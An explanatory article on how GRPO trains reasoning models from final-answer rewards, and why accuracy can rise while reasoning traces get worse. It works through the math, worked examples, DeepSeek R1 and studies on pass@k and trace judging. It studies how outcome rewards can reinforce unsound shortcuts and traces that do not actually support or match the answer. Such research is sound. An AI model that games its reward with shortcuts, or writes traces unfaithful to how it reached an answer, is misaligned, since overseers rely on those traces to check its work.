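# Why Rewarding Only Final Answers in GRPO Can Raise Accuracy While Reasoning Gets Worse

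## How GRPO trains a reasoning model from final answers alone

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Developers use it mainly to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer, on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics with a known result, code with tests, and multiple-choice questions. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and its use spread after DeepSeek trained its R1 models with it in 2025. In each round of training, the model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the algorithm makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

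The reward depends only on the final answer, so two attempts that reach the same correct number earn the same reward, even if one is a clean derivation and the other contains an error that happened not to affect the answer. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning improved. Researchers who examined the reasoning itself, in settings from competition mathematics to questions about videos, found that it sometimes improved along with accuracy, sometimes improved far less than accuracy did, and sometimes got worse while accuracy rose. Working through a single update shows how one algorithm can produce all three results.

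### What the model samples

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a question $q$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $o$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

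$$\pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{|o|} \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $o_t$ is the token at position $t$, $o_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The model's parameters $\theta$ are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Because every token is a random draw, the same question yields different responses on different tries.

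A reasoning model writes a *trace*, also called the chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. A *rollout* is one complete sampled response, including the trace and the answer.

There are two common ways to change what such a model writes. Supervised fine-tuning takes solutions from elsewhere, often from people or a stronger model, and raises the probability of their tokens. Reinforcement learning needs no written solution. It takes rollouts from the model itself, attaches a number to each, and adjusts $\theta$ to make rollouts with positive numbers more probable and rollouts with negative numbers less so. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the GRPO version of this in a simplified form:

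$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

$J$ is the quantity that training is meant to increase, $G$ is the number of rollouts, and $A_i$ is the number assigned to rollout $o_i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $o_i$ more probable. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum over tokens, so making a response more probable means making each of its tokens more probable given the question and the tokens before it. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so a habit that training strengthens on one problem will tend to appear on others.

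### One update, step by step

For each question, the trainer samples a *group* of $G$ rollouts from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a frozen copy of the current policy. Published papers use groups of 8, 16 and 64.

A program checks each rollout and gives it a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The main types of check described in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) are comparing the answer with a reference, running code against unit tests, and testing a constraint such as the layout of the response. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct, perhaps with a small part for format.

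**Comparing.** Each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A rollout that did better than its siblings gets a positive advantage, and one that did worse gets a negative advantage.

**Updating.** The trainer then moves $\theta$ to increase the following objective, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced:

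$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_G}{G}\right]$$

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}, \qquad D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})} - 1$$

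The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions and the groups sampled for them. $S_i$, the contribution of rollout $o_i$, is a sum over its tokens divided by its length. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled, so it starts at 1. The clip function keeps its first argument between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where the developer chooses $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the objective stops growing for a token with a positive advantage once its probability reaches 1.2 times what it was at sampling, and for a token with a negative advantage once its probability falls to 0.8 times what it was.

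Clipping limits how much one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability, but it doesn't identify which tokens should become more or less likely. In some recipes it has no effect. The *DeepSeekMath* runs made only one update per batch of samples, and at that point the ratio between each token's current and old probabilities is still exactly 1.

The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. $D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of that divergence between the policy and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually an earlier version of the same model. It is zero where the two models give a token the same probability and positive elsewhere. For a token that the policy finds twice as probable as the reference does, $D_{i,t}$ is about 0.19. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.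 *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, DeepSeek's later R1-Zero run used 0.001, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) dropped the penalty to encourage exploration. Like clipping, the penalty does not depend on whether a step is valid, so it keeps the policy close to the reference model's bad habits as well as its good ones.

### Eight attempts at one fraction

For example, the trainer samples eight rollouts for the question "Write 16/64 in lowest terms", which is far too easy for a real training run but simple enough to follow.

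| Rollout | What the trace does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Divides both by 4, then by 4 again | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Halves both numbers four times | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Crosses out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | Divides both by 16, gets 1 and 4, then writes the result upside down | 4 | 0 | −1 |
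| 6 | Divides both by 8 and stops | 2/8 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | Works out 64 ÷ 16 as 5 | 1/5 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | Subtracts 16 from 64, then reduces 16/48 | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Four of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

The advantage $A_i$ in the objective has no token index, so every token in a rollout gets the same credit. In rollout 4 that credit goes to crossing out digits, a method that happens to work for 16/64 but fails for almost every other fraction (crossing out the 2s in 12/24 gives 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2). In rollout 5 the model did both divisions correctly and slipped only when it wrote down the result, yet the correct divisions get −1 too. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh,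 Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes how a solution that goes wrong only in its last step is penalised for its good steps.

Within this one group, GRPO reinforces a bad method more than a good one. The good method, dividing top and bottom by 16, gets credit +1 in rollout 1 and −1 in rollout 5, and the two updates largely cancel. Crossing out the sixes, the bad method, appears only once and gets +1, so nothing offsets it.

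Over many questions, training should discourage crossing out digits, because it will usually produce wrong answers, which receive negative advantages. So an outcome reward can discourage bad reasoning, but only through the wrong answers that reasoning causes. Wen and colleagues turned this averaging argument into a theorem, assuming that correct traces reach correct answers more often than incorrect traces do. The argument does not cover flaws that leave the chance of a right answer unchanged, or shortcuts that reach right answers more reliably than honest working does.

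Every token in a rollout gets the same credit, but tokens in shorter rollouts get more weight because the objective divides each rollout's contribution by its length $|o_i|$. If rollout 4 is 10 tokens long and rollout 3 is 60, each token of the crossing-out trace gets six times the weight of a token in the halving. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias toward brevity in correct answers. In wrong answers, the bias favours length, because a longer response gets a smaller penalty per token. A shortcut is often shorter than the derivation it replaces, so the bias may well favour shortcuts, though that depends on the task. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, removes the difference by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group instead.

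The size of the credit also depends on how hard the question is for the model. With 0/1 rewards and a fraction $p$ of the group correct, Mroueh shows that the advantages are

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \ \text{ for a correct rollout}, \qquad A = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \ \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

At $p = 1/2$ these are +1 and −1, as in the table. If only one rollout in eight is correct, that rollout gets about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. Rare successes on hard questions therefore receive the strongest reinforcement, which is sensible when they come from good reasoning. But if the correct answer was a lucky guess at the end of a broken argument, GRPO reinforces the broken argument just as strongly.

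Finally, suppose all eight rollouts had answered 1/4. Every reward would equal the mean of 1, so every advantage would be zero. (In practice the trainer adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The same happens if all eight are wrong. Apart from any KL penalty, a uniform group gives no update. A model that succeeds half the time on a question will produce a uniform group of eight less than 1% of the time, but at a 5% or 95% success rate it will produce one about two-thirds of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, in runs with groups of eight, prompts in its hardest category contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones.

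Popular variants of the algorithm differ mainly in how they treat this spread of rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, Dr. GRPO skips the division, and DAPO discards groups where the standard deviation is zero. None of these choices penalizes a nonsense trace in a group where every answer is correct. Once a model answers a type of question correctly nearly every time, the outcome reward can do little to correct the reasoning behind those answers.

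### From DeepSeekMath to R1-Zero

GRPO started as a less computationally demanding form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict from a partial response how much reward is still to come. This network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* removed the value model and used the group's average reward as the baseline. A value model can, in principle, detect that a response went wrong at a particular token, whereas the group average provides the same baseline for every token in a response.

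Those first runs used a learned reward model, not yet a bare answer check, to score 64 samples for each of about 144,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). The paper also reports runs that rewarded individual steps.

Most later work copies the recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. DeepSeek hypothesized that reasoning patterns defined by people might limit what the model could discover. A short template had the model put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward, from answer matching or code tests, and a format reward for using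 the tags. The team left out learned reward models, including ones that score steps, because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, and training ran for 10,400 steps. The limit on response length started at 32,768 tokens and doubled late in the run. The mathematics questions excluded proofs because they are hard to check automatically. On AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the majority answer over many samples raised it to 86.7%.

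The traces also grew much longer and changed in other ways that nobody had specified. Words associated with checking and doubt, such as "verify", "mistake" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" spiked after about step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as the model developing strategies of reflection and self-correction. The accuracy gains make it plausible that some of this text helps the model reach correct answers, but counting how often "wait" appears doesn't test whether the step after it is valid. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* adds that the growth in length may be partly due to the length bias in the objective.

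Other changes were unwelcome. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single response. DeepSeek suspects the mixing came from the base model's training data, which is mostly in those two languages. The reward neither encouraged nor discouraged mixing, since a correct answer earned the same reward whether the reasoning used one language or both.

For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the team first fine-tuned on thousands of readable traces. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

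$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

An experiment on a smaller 7-billion-parameter model isolated the effect of this reward. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward but held steady when it was included. With the reward, scores on the mathematics benchmark stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly, a drop that DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.

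This is an early and well-documented case in which a property of the trace drifted because the reward didn't measure it, and rewarding that property directly stopped the drift. It is weak evidence about the logic of the traces, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on whether it switches from English to Chinese halfway through.

### What "reasoning quality" can mean

Readability is one of many qualities a person might want in a reasoning trace. Studies of GRPO and related training measure at least five others, and a trace can have one of these qualities without another.

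| Quality | A trace that fails it | What the same trace passes |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Crosses out the sixes in 16/64, concludes 1/4, answers 1/4 | Consistency |
| Consistency | Describes a photo accurately, concludes that the lamp is nearest, answers "box" | Grounding |
| Grounding | Lists two mugs and one plate where the photo shows one mug and two plates, counts three objects, answers 3 | Consistency |
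| Causal importance | Sets out a correct sum line by line, but the model would give the same answer with the trace cut after its first word | Sufficiency |
| Sufficiency | Runs "double the second, add the first" with no numbers, and the model's answer changes if those words go | Causal importance |

*Soundness* is the share of all responses in which the answer is correct and every step leading to it is valid. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use this measure for logic puzzles in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, with a strong language model as the *judge* that grades the steps. Because the denominator is all responses, soundness can never exceed accuracy, and it can rise just because accuracy does. Suppose training raises accuracy from 50% to 80% and soundness from 40% to 56%. Although soundness is higher, the share of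 correct answers that have an invalid step in their reasoning has grown from 20% to 30%.

*Consistency* means that the final answer follows from the trace, whether or not the trace is true. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a video question about golf. In the trace, the model suggested moving the ball to the tee, but it then answered "hit ball with club".

*Grounding* means that the claims in a trace are true of the image or documents given to the model. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) measures it separately from consistency, and its consistency judge is not given the image. A model that misdescribes a picture and then gives an answer that follows from the misdescription therefore counts as consistent.

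The remaining two concern the trace's connection to the answer. *Causal importance* is how much the model's answer changes when its trace is cut short. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by stopping the trace after each token, forcing the model to answer, and comparing the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full trace. If the two probabilities are close even when the trace is stopped near the start, the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing the reasoning.

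*Sufficiency* is whether a reader could recover the answer from the trace without seeing the question. To measure it, Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and have a second model guess it twice, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if the two guesses agree. The test is lenient, as they acknowledge, because a trace can skip necessary steps and still point to one answer, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

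## Competition mathematics: when rewarding answers also rewards sound reasoning

The best evidence that an outcome reward can improve reasoning comes from competition mathematics, mainly from Wen and colleagues, whose averaging theorem came up in the discussion of 16/64. They were responding to evidence that training may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. *DeepSeekMath* reported that GRPO raised a model's accuracy on a single attempt but not its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Later studies found that, given enough attempts, the base model often did better than the trained one.

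### The pass@k dispute

*Pass@k* is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses has the correct answer. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and at large $k$ the measure approximates the set of questions that a model can solve at all. To estimate it for one question, researchers draw $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out the chance that $k$ of the $n$, picked at random, include a correct one:

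$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 99%. If training makes the model always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, its pass@1 and pass@100 are both 60%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images. The RLVR-trained models had higher pass@$k$ at small $k$, but their base models passed them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its GRPO-trained counterpart by about 9 points at $k=128$. In one run, pass@1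 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On two AIME questions, the base model was already likely to write the responses that the trained models gave. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find its existing solutions but adds no new ones and loses some.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports that over three GRPO runs on olympiad-level problems, the average pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about the size of the variation between runs. But pass@256 fell by 39 points on "boundary" questions, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 tries.

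Zhou attributes this to a lack of evidence during training. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct one. Those groups produce no update for the question, while updates from easier questions keep changing the parameters that all questions share, so a rare solution can disappear before GRPO ever reinforces it.

The loss is avoidable. When Zhou held the policy close to the base model on questions the base model had failed in all eight samples, pass@256 rose to 73.0% and pass@1 to 29.0%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 after a teacher guided the model on questions near or beyond the limit of what it could solve and reinforcement learning followed.

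All these figures count correct answers, including lucky guesses, which become more likely as $k$ grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues recognised this risk and read the traces behind the rarest correct answers. On AIME 2024, the base model had produced at least one valid trace for five of six hard questions, and the trained model for four of six (they set aside a seventh question as ambiguous). The sample is tiny, and the check shows only whether a model produced a valid trace at least once, not how often its correct answers came with valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues set out to measure that frequency.

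### Why sound traces gain on average

Their theoretical argument starts by dividing traces into two kinds. A trace is sound if it is logically accurate and complete, whatever answer the model then writes. A sound trace can still precede a wrong answer, as when a model does both divisions correctly and then writes the fraction upside down. Let $p_c$ be the share of traces that are sound, $\alpha$ the probability that a sound trace leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the probability that an unsound one does. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient that shares the letter.)

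The theorem needs two assumptions:

- *Logical coherence*: $\alpha > \beta$. Wen and colleagues justify this by pretraining, which exposes a model to so much text that it should acquire strong logical habits.
- *Stable advantage estimation*: the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values, and its rewards are not all the same.

The average reward in a large group is then a mixture of the two success rates:

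$$\mu = p_c\,\alpha + (1-p_c)\,\beta$$

Since each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. A sound trace earns $\alpha$ on average, so its expected advantage is $(\alpha-\mu)/\sigma$, and an unsound trace's is $(\beta-\mu)/\sigma$. Substituting for $\mu$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

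Because $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the expected advantage is positive for sound traces and negative for unsound ones. On average, GRPO therefore makes sound traces more probable and unsound ones less probable, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

For example, let sound traces succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%, with 40% of traces sound at the start. The mean reward is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54$ and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Out of 100 rollouts:

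| Traces | Right answer (advantage +0.92) | Wrong answer (advantage −1.08) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sound | 36 | 4 | +0.72 |
| 60 unsound | 18 | 42 | −0.48 |

The 18 unsound traces that succeed get the same +0.92 as the sound traces that succeed. Unsound reasoning becomes less common only because the other 42 unsound traces fail. This works well if all 60 share the habits that training weakens. If the 18 came from a distinct habit that seldom fails, an average over all 60 would be a poor guide to what happens to them.

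The proof applies to any property of a response that is associated with higher reward, not just soundness. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why R1-Zero's traces grew longer. If long traces succeed more often than short ones, training makes long traces more likely.

The Price equation in biology is a general form of the same argument. It relates the change in a trait's average to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. Here the covariance between soundness and advantage is $p_c(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$, which is positive under the same condition. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on 20 steps of GRPO with grade-school problems, using patterns of activity inside the network as the traits. The predicted changes closely matched the measured ones, even though the reward depended only on the answers. The experiment supports the selection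 logic behind the theorem, but it does not establish whether soundness covaries with reward, which depends on the task.

### Counting only correct answers with sound traces

To measure soundness on real problems, Wen and colleagues introduced *CoT-Pass@K*, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought. It uses the pass@k formula but counts a response as a success only if its answer is correct and a judge approves its trace. At $K=1$, it matches the soundness measure defined earlier to the extent that the judge is right.

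Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which the developers of the DAPO variant had trained from it. They instructed an 8-billion-parameter judge model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to go through each solution step by step, list calculation errors, logical errors, misused concepts and omissions, and finish with a yes or a no. Since the judge's verdict on the same trace could vary, they ran it three times per trace and reported results under three rules, which accepted a trace if it received at least one yes, a majority of yeses, or three yeses.

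By ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained one as $K$ grew. The results for CoT-Pass@K differed by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Trained model compared with base on CoT-Pass@K | Explanation offered by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Clearly ahead at every $K$ up to 1,024 | The base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning |
| AIME 2025 | Ahead at every $K$ up to 1,024, by a wider margin | The contest took place after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised solutions |
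| MATH-500 and AMC23 | Little difference | The base model already solves these problems within a few tries, through ability or memory |
| Minerva | No improvement | Physics problems with free-form answers differ from DAPO's training set of mathematics with whole-number answers |

One of the base model's AIME 2024 solutions shows what the judge was filtering out. The problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model wrote that perpendicular diagonals make the rhombus a square, which is false. It then placed the crossing point of the diagonals on the hyperbola instead of at the origin. The algebra that followed gave the correct answer, 480, so an outcome reward would have reinforced the whole solution, including both errors.

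In the version published at ICLR in 2026, Wen and colleagues conclude that RLVR can extend a model's reasoning boundary, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had concluded. The disagreement is partly about who checked the reasoning traces, since Yue's team had people read a handful and Wen's team had a small language model read a very large number.

The small 8B judge is bad at catching errors in reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions by newer Qwen models and changed one number in the middle of each trace, but not the final answer. By majority vote, the judge accepted 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals. Requiring three yes votes lowered both rates but didn't help it tell the two groups apart, as it accepted 42% of the altered solutions and 36% of the originals. When the researchers left the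 trace alone and replaced the final answer with a wrong one, the judge still accepted 71%. Repeated votes can average out a judge's random errors, but they can't reveal a kind of mistake it usually misses.

This weakens the AIME result without overturning it. The altered numbers were small slips, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each one affected later steps. A judge could miss a changed digit and still catch a larger error, such as treating a rhombus as a square. Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the metric did separate models of the Qwen2.5 generation, which Wen and colleagues had used. For those models, requiring an approved trace lowered pass@64 by 19.7 points on average, and four judges agreed on that figure to within two points. For newer models, the drop was only 4.1 points.

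A judge may also approve a solution because it looks thorough. Reinforcement learning tends to produce longer traces with more explicit checking, so the judge could approve more of the trained model's solutions even if their reasoning is no sounder. Wen and colleagues did confirm some of the judge's verdicts by hand on the hardest problems. Their AIME results are good evidence that training reduced glaring errors, but much weaker evidence that every step in an approved trace is valid.

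### What happened during training

Comparing a finished model with its base doesn't show when the change occurred, so Wen and colleagues reran the DAPO recipe on Qwen2.5-32B. The run took more than two weeks on 32 GPUs and reached about 44% pass@1, short of the 50% that DAPO's developers had reported. For each question, Wen and colleagues tracked the share of responses with a correct answer and the share of those correct responses whose trace the judge approved.

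The second number, which doesn't rise merely because accuracy does, increased from the earliest steps and throughout the run. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024, whose questions were not in the training set, improved noticeably within the first 20 steps. The theorem predicts this if its first assumption holds.

The traces improved slowly, though. Wen and colleagues called a training question easy if the base model had answered it correctly at least once in 64 tries, and hard otherwise. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with an approved trace. After 180 steps, accuracy was close to 100% on most easy questions, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

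The formula for the expected advantage helps explain why those flaws lasted. Suppose that half the traces on an easy question are sound, and that sound traces succeed 99% of the time and unsound ones 97%. The average advantage is only about +0.07 for sound traces and −0.07 for unsound ones, a tenth the size of the +0.72 in the earlier example. And at 98% accuracy, about 72% of groups of 16 contain only correct answers and so give no update.

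### How a shortcut can overtake sound reasoning

The assumption that $\alpha > \beta$ can hold at the start of training and fail later. Wen and colleagues expect $\alpha$ to rise as reasoning improves, $\beta$ to fall as spurious successes disappear, and the widening gap to speed up further improvement. But $\beta$ is an average over all kinds of unsound traces. Training removes the kinds that give wrong answers and keeps the kinds that give right ones, which pushes $\beta$ up.

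In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) define a strategy as a group of rollouts that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. On MATH-500, these groups corresponded well to recognisable solution methods. Reinforcing one rollout made others that used the same method more probable, but its effect on rollouts that used a different method was much weaker or even opposite. The paper also proves, under its own assumptions, that GRPO and DAPO concentrate nearly all of a model's probability on a single strategy for each question, but the proof does not guarantee that this strategy is valid.

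The following example and its numbers are invented for this reference. A model has three strategies for a type of question. Sound reasoning succeeds 80% of the time, because the working is long and the model sometimes makes slips. A shortcut succeeds 95% of the time, perhaps because the training questions share some pattern in their answers. Poor guesses succeed 10% of the time. The model initially uses these strategies in shares of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, respectively.

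Suppose each strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its success rate lies above or below the current average. Evolutionary game theory calls this replicator dynamics, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as the limit of standard policy updates as the step size shrinks to zero. With fixed success rates $f_i$ and starting shares $x_i(0)$, the solution is

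$$x_i(s) = \frac{x_i(0)\,e^{s f_i}}{\sum_j x_j(0)\,e^{s f_j}}$$

where $s$ stands for the amount of training. Each share is multiplied by $e^{s f_i}$, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to 1.

| $s$ | Sound share | Shortcut share | Guess share | Accuracy | $\beta$ (success rate of all unsound traces) | Correct answers that come from sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 50% |
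| 3 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 22% |

At the start, the theorem's condition holds, with $\alpha$ at 0.80 and $\beta$ at 0.34. Sound reasoning becomes more common at first, mostly replacing guesses. As guesses become rare, most of the remaining unsound traces are shortcuts, and $\beta$ rises. It passes 0.80 just before $s=3$, and from then on sound reasoning succeeds less often than average and its share shrinks. Accuracy rises throughout, so the accuracy curve alone gives no sign of this decline. Comparing the model only at $s=0$ and $s=5$ could also miss it, because sound reasoning is still more common at $s=5$ than at the start.

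The last column declines early, while the sound share is still well above its starting value. In Wen and colleagues' rerun, the corresponding number went up, which suggests that no strong shortcut was taking over, as far as their judge could detect. Competition mathematics may be a favourable case, because it is hard to think of a trick that gives the right whole number between 0 and 999 on 95% of AIME problems without mostly valid working. A multiple-choice question is much easier to get right with unsound reasoning.

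Wen and colleagues acknowledge that logical coherence "may not always hold, potentially leading to the reinforcement of incorrect CoTs", for example when biases from pretraining happen to produce right answers. They suggest that such cases may need human feedback or guidance from solutions that the model did not write itself.

The three-strategy model leaves out several parts of GRPO, including the KL penalty. If the penalty applies to the mix of strategies and the reward is the plain success rate, the same exponential formula gives the best trade-off between reward and penalty, but stopped at $s = 1/\text{coefficient}$. *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04 would stop it at $s=25$, where the sound share is about 3%. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed penalty can't prevent concentration on one strategy when the difference in reward is large enough relative to the penalty.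 The penalty also did little for variety in an experiment by Yue and colleagues, where a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same as with no penalty and made pass@128 much lower.

Mroueh's analysis of the penalty suggests a milder outcome. Treating every response separately, he shows that the ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of each correct response to a question by the same factor. Sound solutions would then make up the same share of correct answers as in the reference model, which is 50% in this example. A real network probably falls somewhere between the two cases, because reinforcing one response also makes similar ones more likely.

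Clipping slows the change without reversing it, and dividing by the standard deviation also affects its speed. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.28 at $s=10$, which increases the shortcut's lead over sound reasoning from 0.30 to 0.53 in units of advantage. The late decline would therefore be faster than the table shows.

The model also holds each strategy's success rate fixed, so its predictions are too pessimistic in some cases. Training can reduce the slips that keep sound reasoning at 80%. If sound reasoning's success rate rose above the shortcut's 95% before the shortcut had replaced it, sound reasoning would start to become more common again.

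## Video questions: answers that contradict the reasoning before them

A model answering a multiple-choice question about a video still has access to the video when it picks an option, so it can write a poor reasoning trace and then choose correctly from the frames. Chen and colleagues documented this in *GRPO-CARE* (June 2025), the source of the golf example, using their own benchmark, SEED-Bench-R1.

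Each question has a stated goal, a first-person video of someone partway through an everyday task, and an image of the current scene. The model has to choose the next action. The correct option is what the person did next in the uncut recording, and the wrong options are other actions from the same video. To answer correctly, the model has to know which actions belong to the task and work out how far the person has got.

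The test questions have three levels of difficulty:

- Level 1 has 2,432 questions from the same set of kitchen recordings as the training data.
- Level 2 has 923 questions about similar tasks, with different people in unfamiliar kitchens.
- Level 3 has 1,321 questions that also cover hobbies, recreation and work, in a range of indoor and outdoor settings.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on 6,000 of the benchmark's 50,269 training questions. For supervised fine-tuning, they used traces written by the 7-billion-parameter model itself and its 72-billion-parameter sibling. For GRPO, they used only a rule-based reward for the answer and its format. Accuracy, in percent, was:

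| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 40.1 | 31.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.2 | 46.3 | 42.7 |
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 |

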